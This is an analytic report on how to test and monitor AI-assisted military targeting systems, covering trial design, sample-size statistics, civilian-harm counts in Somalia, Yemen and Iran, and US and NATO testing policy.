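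Comparing error rates with and without AI can mislead when the AI also increases the number of targets approved. Staff who approve 100 targets a day with 10 percent wrong make 10 mistakes. If AI helps them approve 1,000 a day with 5 percent wrong, they make 50. Evaluators should report the total number of mistakes as well as the rate. They should also report how mistakes cluster, because a faulty software update can cause the same error in every unit on the same day, while one tired analyst affects only a few files.

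Outperforming unassisted teams is not enough under the law, since the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't weaken because earlier staff were careless. A force should require the assisted teams to do better than the unassisted ones and to meet a minimum standard written down before the trial. If neither group meets the minimum, the force's current practice is also inadequate. A third option, such as unassisted teams with twice the staff, may be worth testing because the money for an AI system could pay for people instead.

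### Designing a better trial

A trial could use twelve targeting teams from the units that will use the system. Each team works through two equally difficult scenarios, one with the AI and one on the same platform with the AI functions off. Half the teams start with the AI, and evaluators alternate which scenario is paired with it, so that neither practice nor any remaining difference in difficulty favours one condition. When working without the AI, teams keep their usual tools and get equal time to rehearse. Developers freeze the software and leave the room before the trial starts. Target nominations arrive at the planned wartime rate, which an earlier load test will have covered.

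The scenario needs civilians who behave realistically. For example, a school might open and close at fixed hours, families might move into an empty barracks on the second day, and a truck might carry food in the morning and rockets at night. These events should leave traces in the data, such as traffic, phone signals and social media posts. Armies can already do some of this. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians helped write events involving civilians for Avenger Triad 25, a large US Army exercise in Europe. If the simulation records where everyone is at each minute, evaluators can count the civilians in the blast area of each strike and compare that count with the team's forecast.

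A small group from outside the vendor and the tested units writes the scenario and locks the answers away before the trial begins. They base the answers on the events in the scenario, never on the target database the teams will use.

Some results, such as whether an attack plan would work, can't be checked against a known answer. Experienced officers have to judge these, and they should not know which team produced which plan. Staff put all the plans into one format and remove the timestamps. Each team submits only the plan it would actually carry out, because a set of 300 options would reveal that it had used the software. Two officers score each plan separately and then guess whether the team had AI. If they guess right about half the time, the plans did not reveal who had AI, but if they are right 90 percent of the time, their scores may reflect their opinions of AI.

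Each scenario should also include periods of bad data, when a satellite feed stops, two sources conflict or cloud covers the target. Both groups get the same problems at the same points, and the cloud appears in the data that the software reads. The invented results below show why evaluators should report these periods separately.

| Share of false nominations approved | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
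| Normal data | 20% | 10% |
| Degraded data | 26% | 45% |

A commander who sees both rows can use the AI while the feeds are working and have staff switch it off when they fail.

Evaluators should settle on the measures before the trial starts. These should include false nominations approved, lawful targets rejected, seeded errors caught, simulated civilians killed or injured, and time taken. Evaluators should publish the worst team's results along with the average. The results will probably still be somewhat optimistic, because participants know they are being tested and may look harder for mistakes. Evaluators can later use records from actual strikes to see how optimistic the results were.

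### How many cases are enough

A trial without a single error doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1 percent, 300 cases would pass without an error only about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees none in 300 can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. The general rule is:

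upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A hundred cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 3 percent, and it takes 3,000 such cases to support a claim of below 0.1 percent. Even a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 errors in a campaign of 13,000 targets, like the one against Iran.

One error doesn't ruin a trial, but the evaluator then needs more cases to make the same claim.

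| Errors seen | Independent cases needed to support "below 1 percent" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The evaluator has to set the number of cases and the number of errors allowed before the trial. An evaluator who plans for 299 cases, sees an error and continues to 473 gives the system a second chance to pass, so the trial no longer provides 95 percent confidence. The same problem arises if developers fix the error and rerun the same cases, so a repaired system needs new ones. Good systems also often fail small trials. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, has a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. A larger trial that allows some errors gives such a system a better chance of passing, so a vendor confident in its product should prefer one.

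Only cases in which the error could happen count towards *n*. If a trial has 300 nominations but only 20 are false, *n* is 20 when measuring how many false ones get through. If reviewers catch all 20, the evaluator can conclude only that they miss fewer than about 14 percent. If they catch 85 out of 100, the evaluator can be confident that they catch at least about 78 percent, which is not quite enough to support a claim of 80 percent.

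Comparing two groups takes even more cases. Suppose unassisted reviewers approve 15 percent of false nominations and assisted reviewers approve 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, evaluators need about 680 independent false nominations in each group. They need fewer if every team works both with and without AI, because each team is then compared with itself.

### Why a thousand decisions can count as 170

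Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent. A careless reviewer makes many mistakes and a careful one makes few, so the fiftieth decision from one person tells evaluators less than the first decision from someone new. Statisticians describe this with a within-reviewer correlation, which is 0 if knowing who decided tells you nothing and 1 if each person's decisions are all alike. The usual correction is:

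effective number of cases = total decisions ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of decisions per reviewer and *r* is the correlation. If 20 reviewers each decide 50 cases and *r* is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 1,000 decisions count as about 170 independent decisions. If none of them is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.8 percent instead of 0.3 percent. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, that means up to about 230 errors instead of 39.

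| Reviewers | Cases each | Total decisions | Effective number at *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 60 | 9 | 540 | 300 |

Giving the same 20 people ten times as many cases adds almost nothing, and their effective sample size can never exceed 200. Sixty reviewers with nine cases each give an effective sample size of 300 with about half the original number of decisions. Those reviewers need different sets of cases, because if all 60 see the same nine, the trial covers only nine cases.

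Evaluators have to estimate the correlation from a pilot study. If it is 0.05, the original 1,000 decisions are equivalent to 290 independent ones, and if it is 0.2, to 93. The correction is approximate, particularly when errors are very rare, so evaluators should report the result for a range of plausible correlations.

The same arithmetic applies to software. One DASH 2 vendor's 6,000 solutions covered only about 20 problems. If solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 would be equivalent to about 194 independent cases. The true correlation is probably higher, because a tool that misreads a problem may get all 300 or so solutions to that problem wrong.

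Correlation also limits trials of whole teams. If results within each team have a correlation of 0.1, twelve teams can provide the equivalent of at most 120 independent cases, however long the trial lasts. That is too few to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent. A force can use the full trial to compare ways of working and find where errors get through. It can then estimate rare error rates in a separate, simpler test with many more reviewers.

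### When a result stops applying

Even a very large sample shows only how a system performs under the conditions of the trial. Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. A force can't count on someone noticing, so it should decide in advance which changes call for a new test.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
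|---|---|---|
| Model or settings | A new language model, or a lower threshold for nominations | The test of the model alone, then seeded errors with reviewers |
| Data | A new satellite feed, or a different target database | The check of sampled records, then seeded errors through the whole workflow |
| Place or season | A move from desert to city, or from summer to snow | The model test and the base rate estimate with local data, then a trial with local patterns of civilian life |
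| Enemy | An armed group starts moving rockets in food trucks | New scenarios with new answers, for the model and for the teams |
| Staffing | Reservists replace an experienced team, or a shift loses a third of its reviewers | Seeded errors and a load test; the test of the model alone still holds |

The Air Force's plans will make such changes frequent. It wants to swap tools from competing companies in and out of the same workflow, which should make it easier to replace a bad one. But if seven developers each offered a tool for each of the three steps in the May 2026 workflow, there would be 343 possible combinations. Evaluators can't run a full trial of every combination, and testing each tool alone would miss errors that arise when one tool mishandles another's output. The practical answer is to approve a few tested combinations and block the rest.

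Officials also want to move tools from these unclassified experiments onto classified networks after validating them. The data will be different there, and DASH 3's best tool depended on its developers' careful preparation of the data. Its 97 percent result is therefore a reason to test it on the classified network, but doesn't establish that it will perform as well there.

Minor updates, such as security patches, need a less extensive test. Evaluators can run a stored set of 1,000 cases through the old and new versions. If every output is identical, the update probably hasn't affected targeting. If 40 outputs differ, evaluators read those 40 and decide whether to repeat more of the full test. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run each case several times on both versions and look for a change larger than the usual variation.

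Enemies and towns also change without notice, so every trial result should have an expiry date, perhaps six months in peacetime and much less in war. If a new version of the system arrives mid-campaign and there is no time to test it, the force can keep using the old one.

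## Checking performance during war

A trial predicts how a targeting workflow will perform, and a force can check the prediction only by keeping records once the war starts. Reviewers may search less carefully when no evaluator is watching, and the enemy's tactics and the base rate change during the war. A force that approved its system in January should still be measuring it in March, using the same definition of an error so that it can compare the results.

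### What to record for each nomination

Every nomination needs its own record, whether or not it leads to an attack. The platform should fill in most of the entries, because a reviewer with 45 seconds per file won't complete a form.

| Entry | What evaluators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, threshold and settings | Whether errors began with a particular update |
| What each AI function contributed | Whether the software found the target, ranked it or only summarised the file |
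| Date and source of the newest observation | Whether errors come from old data |
| A copy of what the reviewer saw, including warnings | Whether anyone could have noticed the error |
| Waiting time and time spent on review | Whether errors rise as reviews get shorter |
| The reviewer's decision and reason | Which kinds of mistake people catch |
| Rules of engagement and level of approval | Whether a change in policy, rather than software, explains a change in results |
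| Expected civilian harm | Whether forecasts were too low |
| Outcome: struck, rejected, held or expired | Which nominations still need checking |
| Later findings on who or what was there, with their source | Whether the nomination was correct |

The AI entry needs more detail than yes or no. If every strike passes through a platform like Maven, the answer would always be "yes", so it would not help explain what happened in a particular strike.

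A US strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Asked whether AI had caused the error, a US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of The Independent's article, also quotes a US official who said that the military had been using computer vision to find possible threats. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check either. "No indication" may mean only that nobody was required to record the use of AI. The military first acknowledged in late 2024 that the strike had probably killed civilians, and in July 2025 a Pentagon report confirmed a man's death, so the entry for later findings in a strike's record has to stay open for years.

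Maven's part in a 2019 strike took even longer to become public. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The image model succeeded in detecting the vehicle, but whether this was also a false nomination depends on who was inside. A record of what the commander knew about the occupants would show what human judgment added to the model's detection.

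Evaluators can use such records during the campaign. They shouldn't seed errors into a live queue, since a false nomination that reviewers miss could lead to a real strike. It is safer to draw 100 approved nominations at random each week, before the strikes if possible, and mix them with rejected ones. Experienced reviewers then judge all of them with ample time and new images, without knowing the original decisions. If the trials predicted that 10 percent of approvals would be wrong, the reviewers should find about 10 errors a week among the approved nominations. Chance alone would produce 19 or more about once in 200 weeks, so a result that high almost certainly means something has changed. The force should decide in advance how it will respond, for instance by raising the threshold, adding reviewers or returning to an earlier model.

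A sudden fall in the share of nominations that reviewers reject is an easier warning sign to track, but it could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking the nominations.

### Nominations that nobody attacked

A force that investigates only its strikes can't tell whether its errors come from a bad model or careless reviewers. Suppose it approves and strikes 523 targets and later finds that 95 of them, or 18 percent, were not lawful. This could happen as in the earlier example, where a poor model produced 925 nominations, 475 of them false, and reviewers caught 80 percent of the false ones. It could also happen if a much better model produced only those 523 nominations and reviewers approved every one without reading it, and the approved files would look the same.

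Evaluators can see the difference in the rejected files, because reviewers who approve everything leave none and the careful reviewers left 402. A rejection doesn't prove that the nomination was false, so evaluators draw a random sample of 100 rejected files and independently establish what was there. If five were lawful targets and the rest were false, about 382 of the 402 rejected nominations were probably false and about 20 were lawful targets. Adding the 95 false nominations that reviewers approved gives about 477 out of 925, so just over half of the model's nominations were wrong and reviewers caught about 80 percent of the errors.

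Approved nominations that nobody struck are useful for checking accuracy because the evidence is still there. A bomb may destroy the papers and vehicles, and kill the witnesses, that could show what a building was used for. If a force approved an attack on a truck but had no aircraft available, analysts can watch whether people unload rockets or food from it. Commanders usually strike the highest priorities first, so the unstruck nominations aren't a random sample. Evaluators should compare struck and unstruck nominations of similar priority before applying one group's error rate to the other.

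None of these files includes a target that the system never nominated. To count missed targets, evaluators still need a random sample of everything the system screened.

### Deaths that aerial images miss

When a nomination leads to a strike, the hardest thing to record is who died. Damage assessment is mainly meant to establish whether the weapon destroyed the target, and it relies heavily on drone and satellite images. These images can show a collapsed roof but not the people under it, and analysts have no reason to look for people nobody saw enter the building.

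Assessments can also easily miss harm to people outside the area they cover. Airwars reports that alleged US strikes in Bandar-e Kuhestak, Iran, on 1 September 2026 killed five people and injured up to 74 at a wedding and in the surrounding area. A telecommunications tower stood 110 to 130 metres from the celebration. If the tower was the target, an assessment limited to the tower could record a successful strike with no civilian casualties.

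An image rarely shows who the dead were, even when the bodies are visible. After a strike in Somalia in August 2018, US Africa Command said it had killed four terrorists and no civilians, and its internal assessment dismissed claims to the contrary. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International investigated the same strike by interviewing seven people, including witnesses, people who had seen the bodies and some who knew the victims. The Nation's *Death From Above* argues that the United States lacked the capacity to gather good information on the ground in Somalia. Without that information, it would be harder both to choose targets and to check afterward who had died.

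A force can estimate how much civilian harm it misses in aerial images by investigating a random sample of strikes more fully, with interviews, hospital records and local news. The sample has to include strikes where the aerial assessment found no civilian harm. If images show civilian harm in 3 of 100 strikes and the fuller investigation finds it in 15, the images reveal a fifth of the harmful strikes.

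### Official and independent counts

The US Defense Department's annual report on civilian casualties, which became public in August 2026, covers operations in 2025. In Yemen that year, US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks. The department accepted that three incidents there had killed 153 civilians: 80 at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five in the capital, Sanaa. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The department accepted about two-thirds as many deaths as Airwars counted, but only a tenth as many incidents.

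Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the US military. If official recognition depends on such referrals, strikes in places without local reporters will look harmless. Independent counts can also be too low. In Sanaa, the department accepted five deaths, while Airwars had initially found three or four. The United States is one of very few countries whose militaries publish such a report.

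The August report does not cover the 2026 war with Iran, and there is no official total of civilian deaths from US strikes in that war. Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) reports that by late September neither the White House nor the Pentagon had publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike or for missiles that killed 21 civilians in Lamerd the same day.

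For the first 40 days of the Iran war, Airwars tracked 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries. The figure counts incidents rather than deaths and isn't limited to US strikes. Airwars' archive for the war also includes harm by Iran, such as a report that debris from intercepted drones injured two people in Dubai.

Estimates of deaths inside Iran come mainly from Iranian human rights groups and combine deaths from US and Israeli strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a summary of a joint report with two other organisations, cites a minimum of 1,443 civilians killed by 23 March, including 217 children. For the full 40 days, the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) documented 1,701 civilian deaths, while Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives a much lower figure. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing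 Damage in Iran* reports a range of 1,030 to 2,362 across sources. It attributes the uncertainty to an internet blackout, limits on journalists and munitions that initially left about 40 percent of the bodies unidentifiable.

The war's timing also made civilian harm harder to count. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* points out that documentation becomes fragmented when one violent episode follows another, and this war began weeks after the Iranian state had killed many protesters.

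The table adds Airwars' figures for the war against Islamic State and those in its *US Forces in Somalia*, which include only incidents with fair sourcing or official confirmation.

| Campaign | Civilian deaths, independent counts | Civilian deaths accepted by the military |
|---|---|---|
| US-led war against Islamic State | At least 8,198 | 1,437 |
| Somalia, 2007 to 2025 | 91 to 167 | 5 |
| Yemen, 2025 | At least 224 | 153 |
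| Iran, first 40 days of the 2026 war | 1,030 to 2,362, from US and Israeli strikes | No total published |

A force that checked its targeting in Somalia only against official findings would have counted about 5 percent of the civilian deaths in Airwars' lowest estimate. With so few known deaths, the force would also find it almost impossible to tell whether new software had made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

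### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the most direct attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after an AI targeting system arrived. Shabibi's analysis relies on Manson's account that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and compares the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

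| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. If Maven helped US forces find more targets, as its designers intended, it could have contributed to the first 35 deaths without making any single strike more dangerous.

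The timing doesn't establish that Maven contributed to either number. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI.

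The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline. The new designation came before December 2017, so some of the 64 strikes may have taken place under the looser rules. The War Horse cites a New York Times report that the Obama administration had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016, to protect American and African troops. The number of the 153 later strikes that involved AI is classified, but some may not have, because special operators in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it.

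Chance could also explain part of the change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The death counts are even less stable, because one strike on a crowded building can add a dozen deaths.

The counts also depend on which reports Airwars accepts. The 25 and 79 deaths add up to 104 in four years, more than Airwars' lowest estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, so the analysis probably includes incidents with weaker sourcing or ones that Airwars added later. Airwars built the Somalia database from official statements, local and international news, social media and internal military documents that journalists had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (The Intercept, 2020). If local reporting improved after 2017, recorded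 deaths could have risen even if actual deaths had not.

Repeating the comparison with today's software is getting harder. US forces launched at least 104 strikes in Somalia from January through November 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), but Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

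### Has AI reduced civilian harm?

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir's spokesperson replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no strike data.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the US research organisation CNA, makes a better case for AI than Palantir's reply does. It examined thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify what had led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot attacked a place where there were civilians and friendly forces after wrongly connecting it with information about a threat. Software that compares an aim point with the known positions of civilians could plausibly stop such an attack. The study is good evidence that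 AI could prevent some kinds of error, but it doesn't measure whether any fielded system has done so.

The Iran war has the most favourable numbers. Hengaw reported 1,030 civilian deaths, and US forces hit more than 13,000 targets. That is about 0.08 deaths per target, even with deaths from Israeli strikes included. In Somalia before Maven, the figure was 0.39 per strike. If the rise within Somalia proved that AI increases harm, this comparison would also prove that AI cuts harm by about 80 percent.

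Neither inference is sound. A "target" in Iran and a "strike" in Somalia aren't the same unit, since one attack can include several targets. The wars also differed in what US forces attacked. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) reports that they damaged or sank 155 Iranian vessels, and a warship at sea usually has no civilians nearby. Using NIAC's highest death toll more than doubles the Iranian figure, to 0.18. The share of civilians among the dead is just as uncertain. Hengaw puts it at 13.5 percent, but 2,362 civilians out of Hengaw's total of 7,650 dead would be 31 percent.

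Gaza gives reason to doubt that software explains the difference. Israel used the Gospel and Lavender in that campaign and struck 11,000 targets in 23 days. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month, which is about 0.42 civilian deaths per target if the pace of strikes held steady. Where the targets are, who lives around them and how much harm commanders accept may affect this rate far more than whether AI helped to find the targets.

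A low rate per target can also accompany a high total. At 0.08, 13,000 targets still mean about 1,000 civilian deaths.

Critics who say that AI has increased harm lack the same data. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised these systems for selecting targets rather than for protecting civilians. This reasonably explains how harm could rise but doesn't measure it. The journalist Azmat Khan told Responsible Statecraft that the bombing of Iran repeated problems from her investigations of earlier US air wars, above all the misidentification of civilians. This suggests that new technology has not removed those errors, but showing whether they have become more or less common would require an error rate for each war.

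### Data that could isolate the effect

To isolate the effect of AI, evaluators need to compare strikes that are as similar as possible except in their use of AI. For each strike, they need to know the AI's role, the kind of target, the rules in force, the weapon and the number of people nearby, and they need an investigation of who died. The investigators should use the same method for every strike and shouldn't know which strikes involved AI.

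A force can measure the effect of new software most clearly when it can't give it to everyone at once. It can choose at random which teams get the software first, keep the rules the same for all teams and compare results until the others get it. Suppose that 15 of every 100 strikes harmed civilians in both groups before the change. Afterwards, the figure rises to 18 for teams with the software and 22 for those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison of the first teams alone would suggest that the software had increased harm, even though the rate rose more among teams without it. Evaluators should also compare the total number of people harmed, in case the software led to more strikes.

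After a campaign ends, evaluators can use the logs to match strikes that began with an AI nomination with similar strikes that did not. For example, they might compare two attacks on similar warehouses in similar towns in the same week. This is weaker evidence, because commanders may have used AI for the harder cases.

Either comparison needs many strikes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 15 harmful strikes per 100, evaluators need about 900 strikes in each group, and more if strikes by the same team tend to have similar results. The Somalia analysis had 217 strikes in total. The campaign against Iran hit more than 13,000 targets, so the US military may already have enough cases for such a study if it logged what the AI did and is willing to investigate who died.

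## Who tests and who decides whether to use the system

Only the armed force has the logs that such a study would need. The company that built the model usually can't see them, and neither can the researchers who count deaths. Each party can test what it has access to and must rely on others for the rest.

| Party | What it can test | What it usually cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, on public or purpose-made cases | The classified data, screens and people around it |
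| Integrator, such as Palantir | The assembled platform and how its parts pass data | How units use it in war, unless the force shares its logs |
| Armed force | The whole workflow, with its own reviewers and records | How the developer trained the model |
| Independent test office | The same workflow, with less of a stake in the result | Systems outside its remit, or more systems than its staff can cover |
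| Legal advisers | Whether target descriptions and thresholds are lawful | Error rates, unless someone else measures them |
| Outside researchers | Public models, replica interfaces and harm after strikes | The real workflow and its test results |

The developer's tests are the furthest removed from how a targeting cell uses the system. Shoker and Dorsey report that the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards and do not use the law of war as a criterion when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. New laws may not change this. An Illinois bill, SB315, would make companies evaluate "catastrophic risks", but frameworks for such risks have focused on dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons and left out decision support.

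A developer could do more testing without seeing any secrets. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) proposes a separate benchmark for each kind of mission, and specialist teams that try to trick a system into breaking the law. Callahan has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for Scale AI, which sells such evaluations. But a project the company ran with CSIS supports it. The project found that language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India, a difference that a general test could easily have missed.

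Callahan also wants benchmarks for proportionality. A benchmark can check whether a model suggests a smaller munition that would spare a nearby clinic, but it can't determine whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

The integrator and the force can test much more, but both may want the system to pass. Palantir earns money when forces adopt its platform, and the officers who run a force's trial may answer to a commander who has already promised a certain number of strikes a day. An independent office has less reason to favour either result. Legal advisers need the error rates from all of these tests to judge which precautions are feasible.

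### What official policies require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It calls for realistic trials against enemies who adapt, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

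Little of this applies to targeting software. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems and exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It therefore probably does not cover software that nominates targets for people to approve. A platform that sends fire orders to artillery on approval is harder to classify.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. In the same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no updated version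 seems to have been published since. The test methods may stay secret, because the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help evaluators, since the version they tested can't change without notice. But it also means a developer that discovers a fault can't fix it without approval, so the contract should require the company to report faults and the force to respond within a set time.

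NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Callahan lists the strategy's six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy also aims for a verifiable testing framework, but members have to turn these principles into trials. The need for trials at full speed is growing. Human Rights Watch reports that British forces tried a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, where its backers said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

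The next table includes the Pentagon's 2024 test manual for AI-enabled systems, which a load test can draw on.

| Policy | Does it cover software that only nominates targets? | Does it require tests with operators at operational speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not | It requires realistic tests, but its general policy sets no working speed |
| Pentagon test manual | Yes, but not language models | Partly: testers measure workload and whether users notice unexpected behaviour |
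| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | No: it orders standard test methods without describing them |
| NATO's revised strategy | Yes | None of its six principles sets a working speed |

So a force could follow all four policies and still not know how many false nominations its reviewers approve at 45 seconds each.

### An invented targeting program

Rules for buying software could close this gap, because a program has to plan its tests before anyone runs them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the current rules do so. They invented a program called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals into recommendations that a person accepts or rejects. As a paper exercise, they took it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For comparison,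 they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

The exercise had five episodes: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance after fielding, and human oversight. The author with experience in defence acquisition rated the official guidance for each one. "Explicit" meant the guidance gave direct instructions, such as who must do what or what triggers a decision. "Partial" meant it was relevant but too vague for programs to apply consistently, and "Absent" meant there was nothing useful. The author rated testing "Explicit" and the other four "Partial". The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner.

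Human oversight received a "Partial" rating because the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI include accountability, limits on use and a way to override the system, but the pathway doesn't require a plan for any of them. It also has no fixed checkpoint for confirming that oversight will work. A program could therefore enter development before anyone has decided how a reviewer would override the system.

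Even the "Explicit" label for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Program staff who don't know about this guidance may write tests suited to ordinary software, where the same input always gives the same output. The maintenance rules set no standard trigger for reapproving a system after its model changes, so staff may treat a new model as a routine update. Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI programs, with required documents on training data, oversight, and the conditions for retraining a model or returning to an earlier one.

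One person did all the rating, so another expert might have drawn the line between "Explicit" and "Partial" elsewhere. The study covers only documents collected in November 2025, before the presidential memorandum, not real programs. It shows what a program office could leave out while following the rules, but a careful office may do far more than the rules require.

### Fewer people to do the work

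Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for overseeing standards for realistic trials, judging whether the weapons it oversees met those standards, and setting rules for collecting data after weapons are fielded. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Test offices inside the armed services can still run trials, but fewer people outside the services can check them.

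Cutting the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from about 40 people to nine also removed people who knew how to write civilians into an exercise, a skill that a realistic targeting trial needs. Shoker and Dorsey add that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. If the review leaves fewer lawyers in targeting cells, each will have less time per file.

The June memorandum could rebuild some capacity elsewhere, since it orders agencies to hire AI specialists and train their staff. But the Pentagon has to submit its test methods through the director of the National Security Agency, which specializes in protecting systems from spies and tampering. That expertise is valuable against an enemy who poisons the training data, though it is less obviously suited to testing whether a tired reviewer will notice a school in the target area.

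The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* warns that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". It recommends that Congress write the memorandum's main elements into law, which would make them harder for a later administration to drop.

### Proposals in Geneva and Washington

At the United Nations' informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch backed a call by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions, such as ensuring that systems are reliable, explainable and traceable, and that they work at a speed and scale within their users' "cognitive capacities". Human Rights Watch also asked states to develop common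 good practices for testing, legal review, auditing and reviews after an attack.

The condition on cognitive capacities is the easiest to check, with a load test. Explainability is harder to check because explanations can also make errors more likely to go unnoticed. The proposal also leaves open what counts as the "basis" for a decision. A system like Lavender, which produces a list of people, surely counts, but a map on which an analyst happens to notice a launcher might not.

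Forces could still test systems under a moratorium, because trials don't require real targets. But a moratorium would need the agreement of states that are expanding their use of AI. The US memorandum, signed in the same month, orders agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent harm if it shortened testing. He asked about friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations, and whether anyone was assigned to address the risk these systems pose to civilians. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

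Congress heard outside experts on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for governance. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The notice lists no Pentagon official or company representative, so probably nobody there could say how reviewers had performed in a test.

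Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, have since suggested what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting. Congress would learn a great deal from knowing how many nominations reviewers handled per hour in the latest trial and what share of the false ones they rejected.

### Approve, limit, retest or refuse

Whoever receives the test results can approve the system, approve it with limits, reject it or order another test. The limits can cover location, type of target or number of targets per hour.

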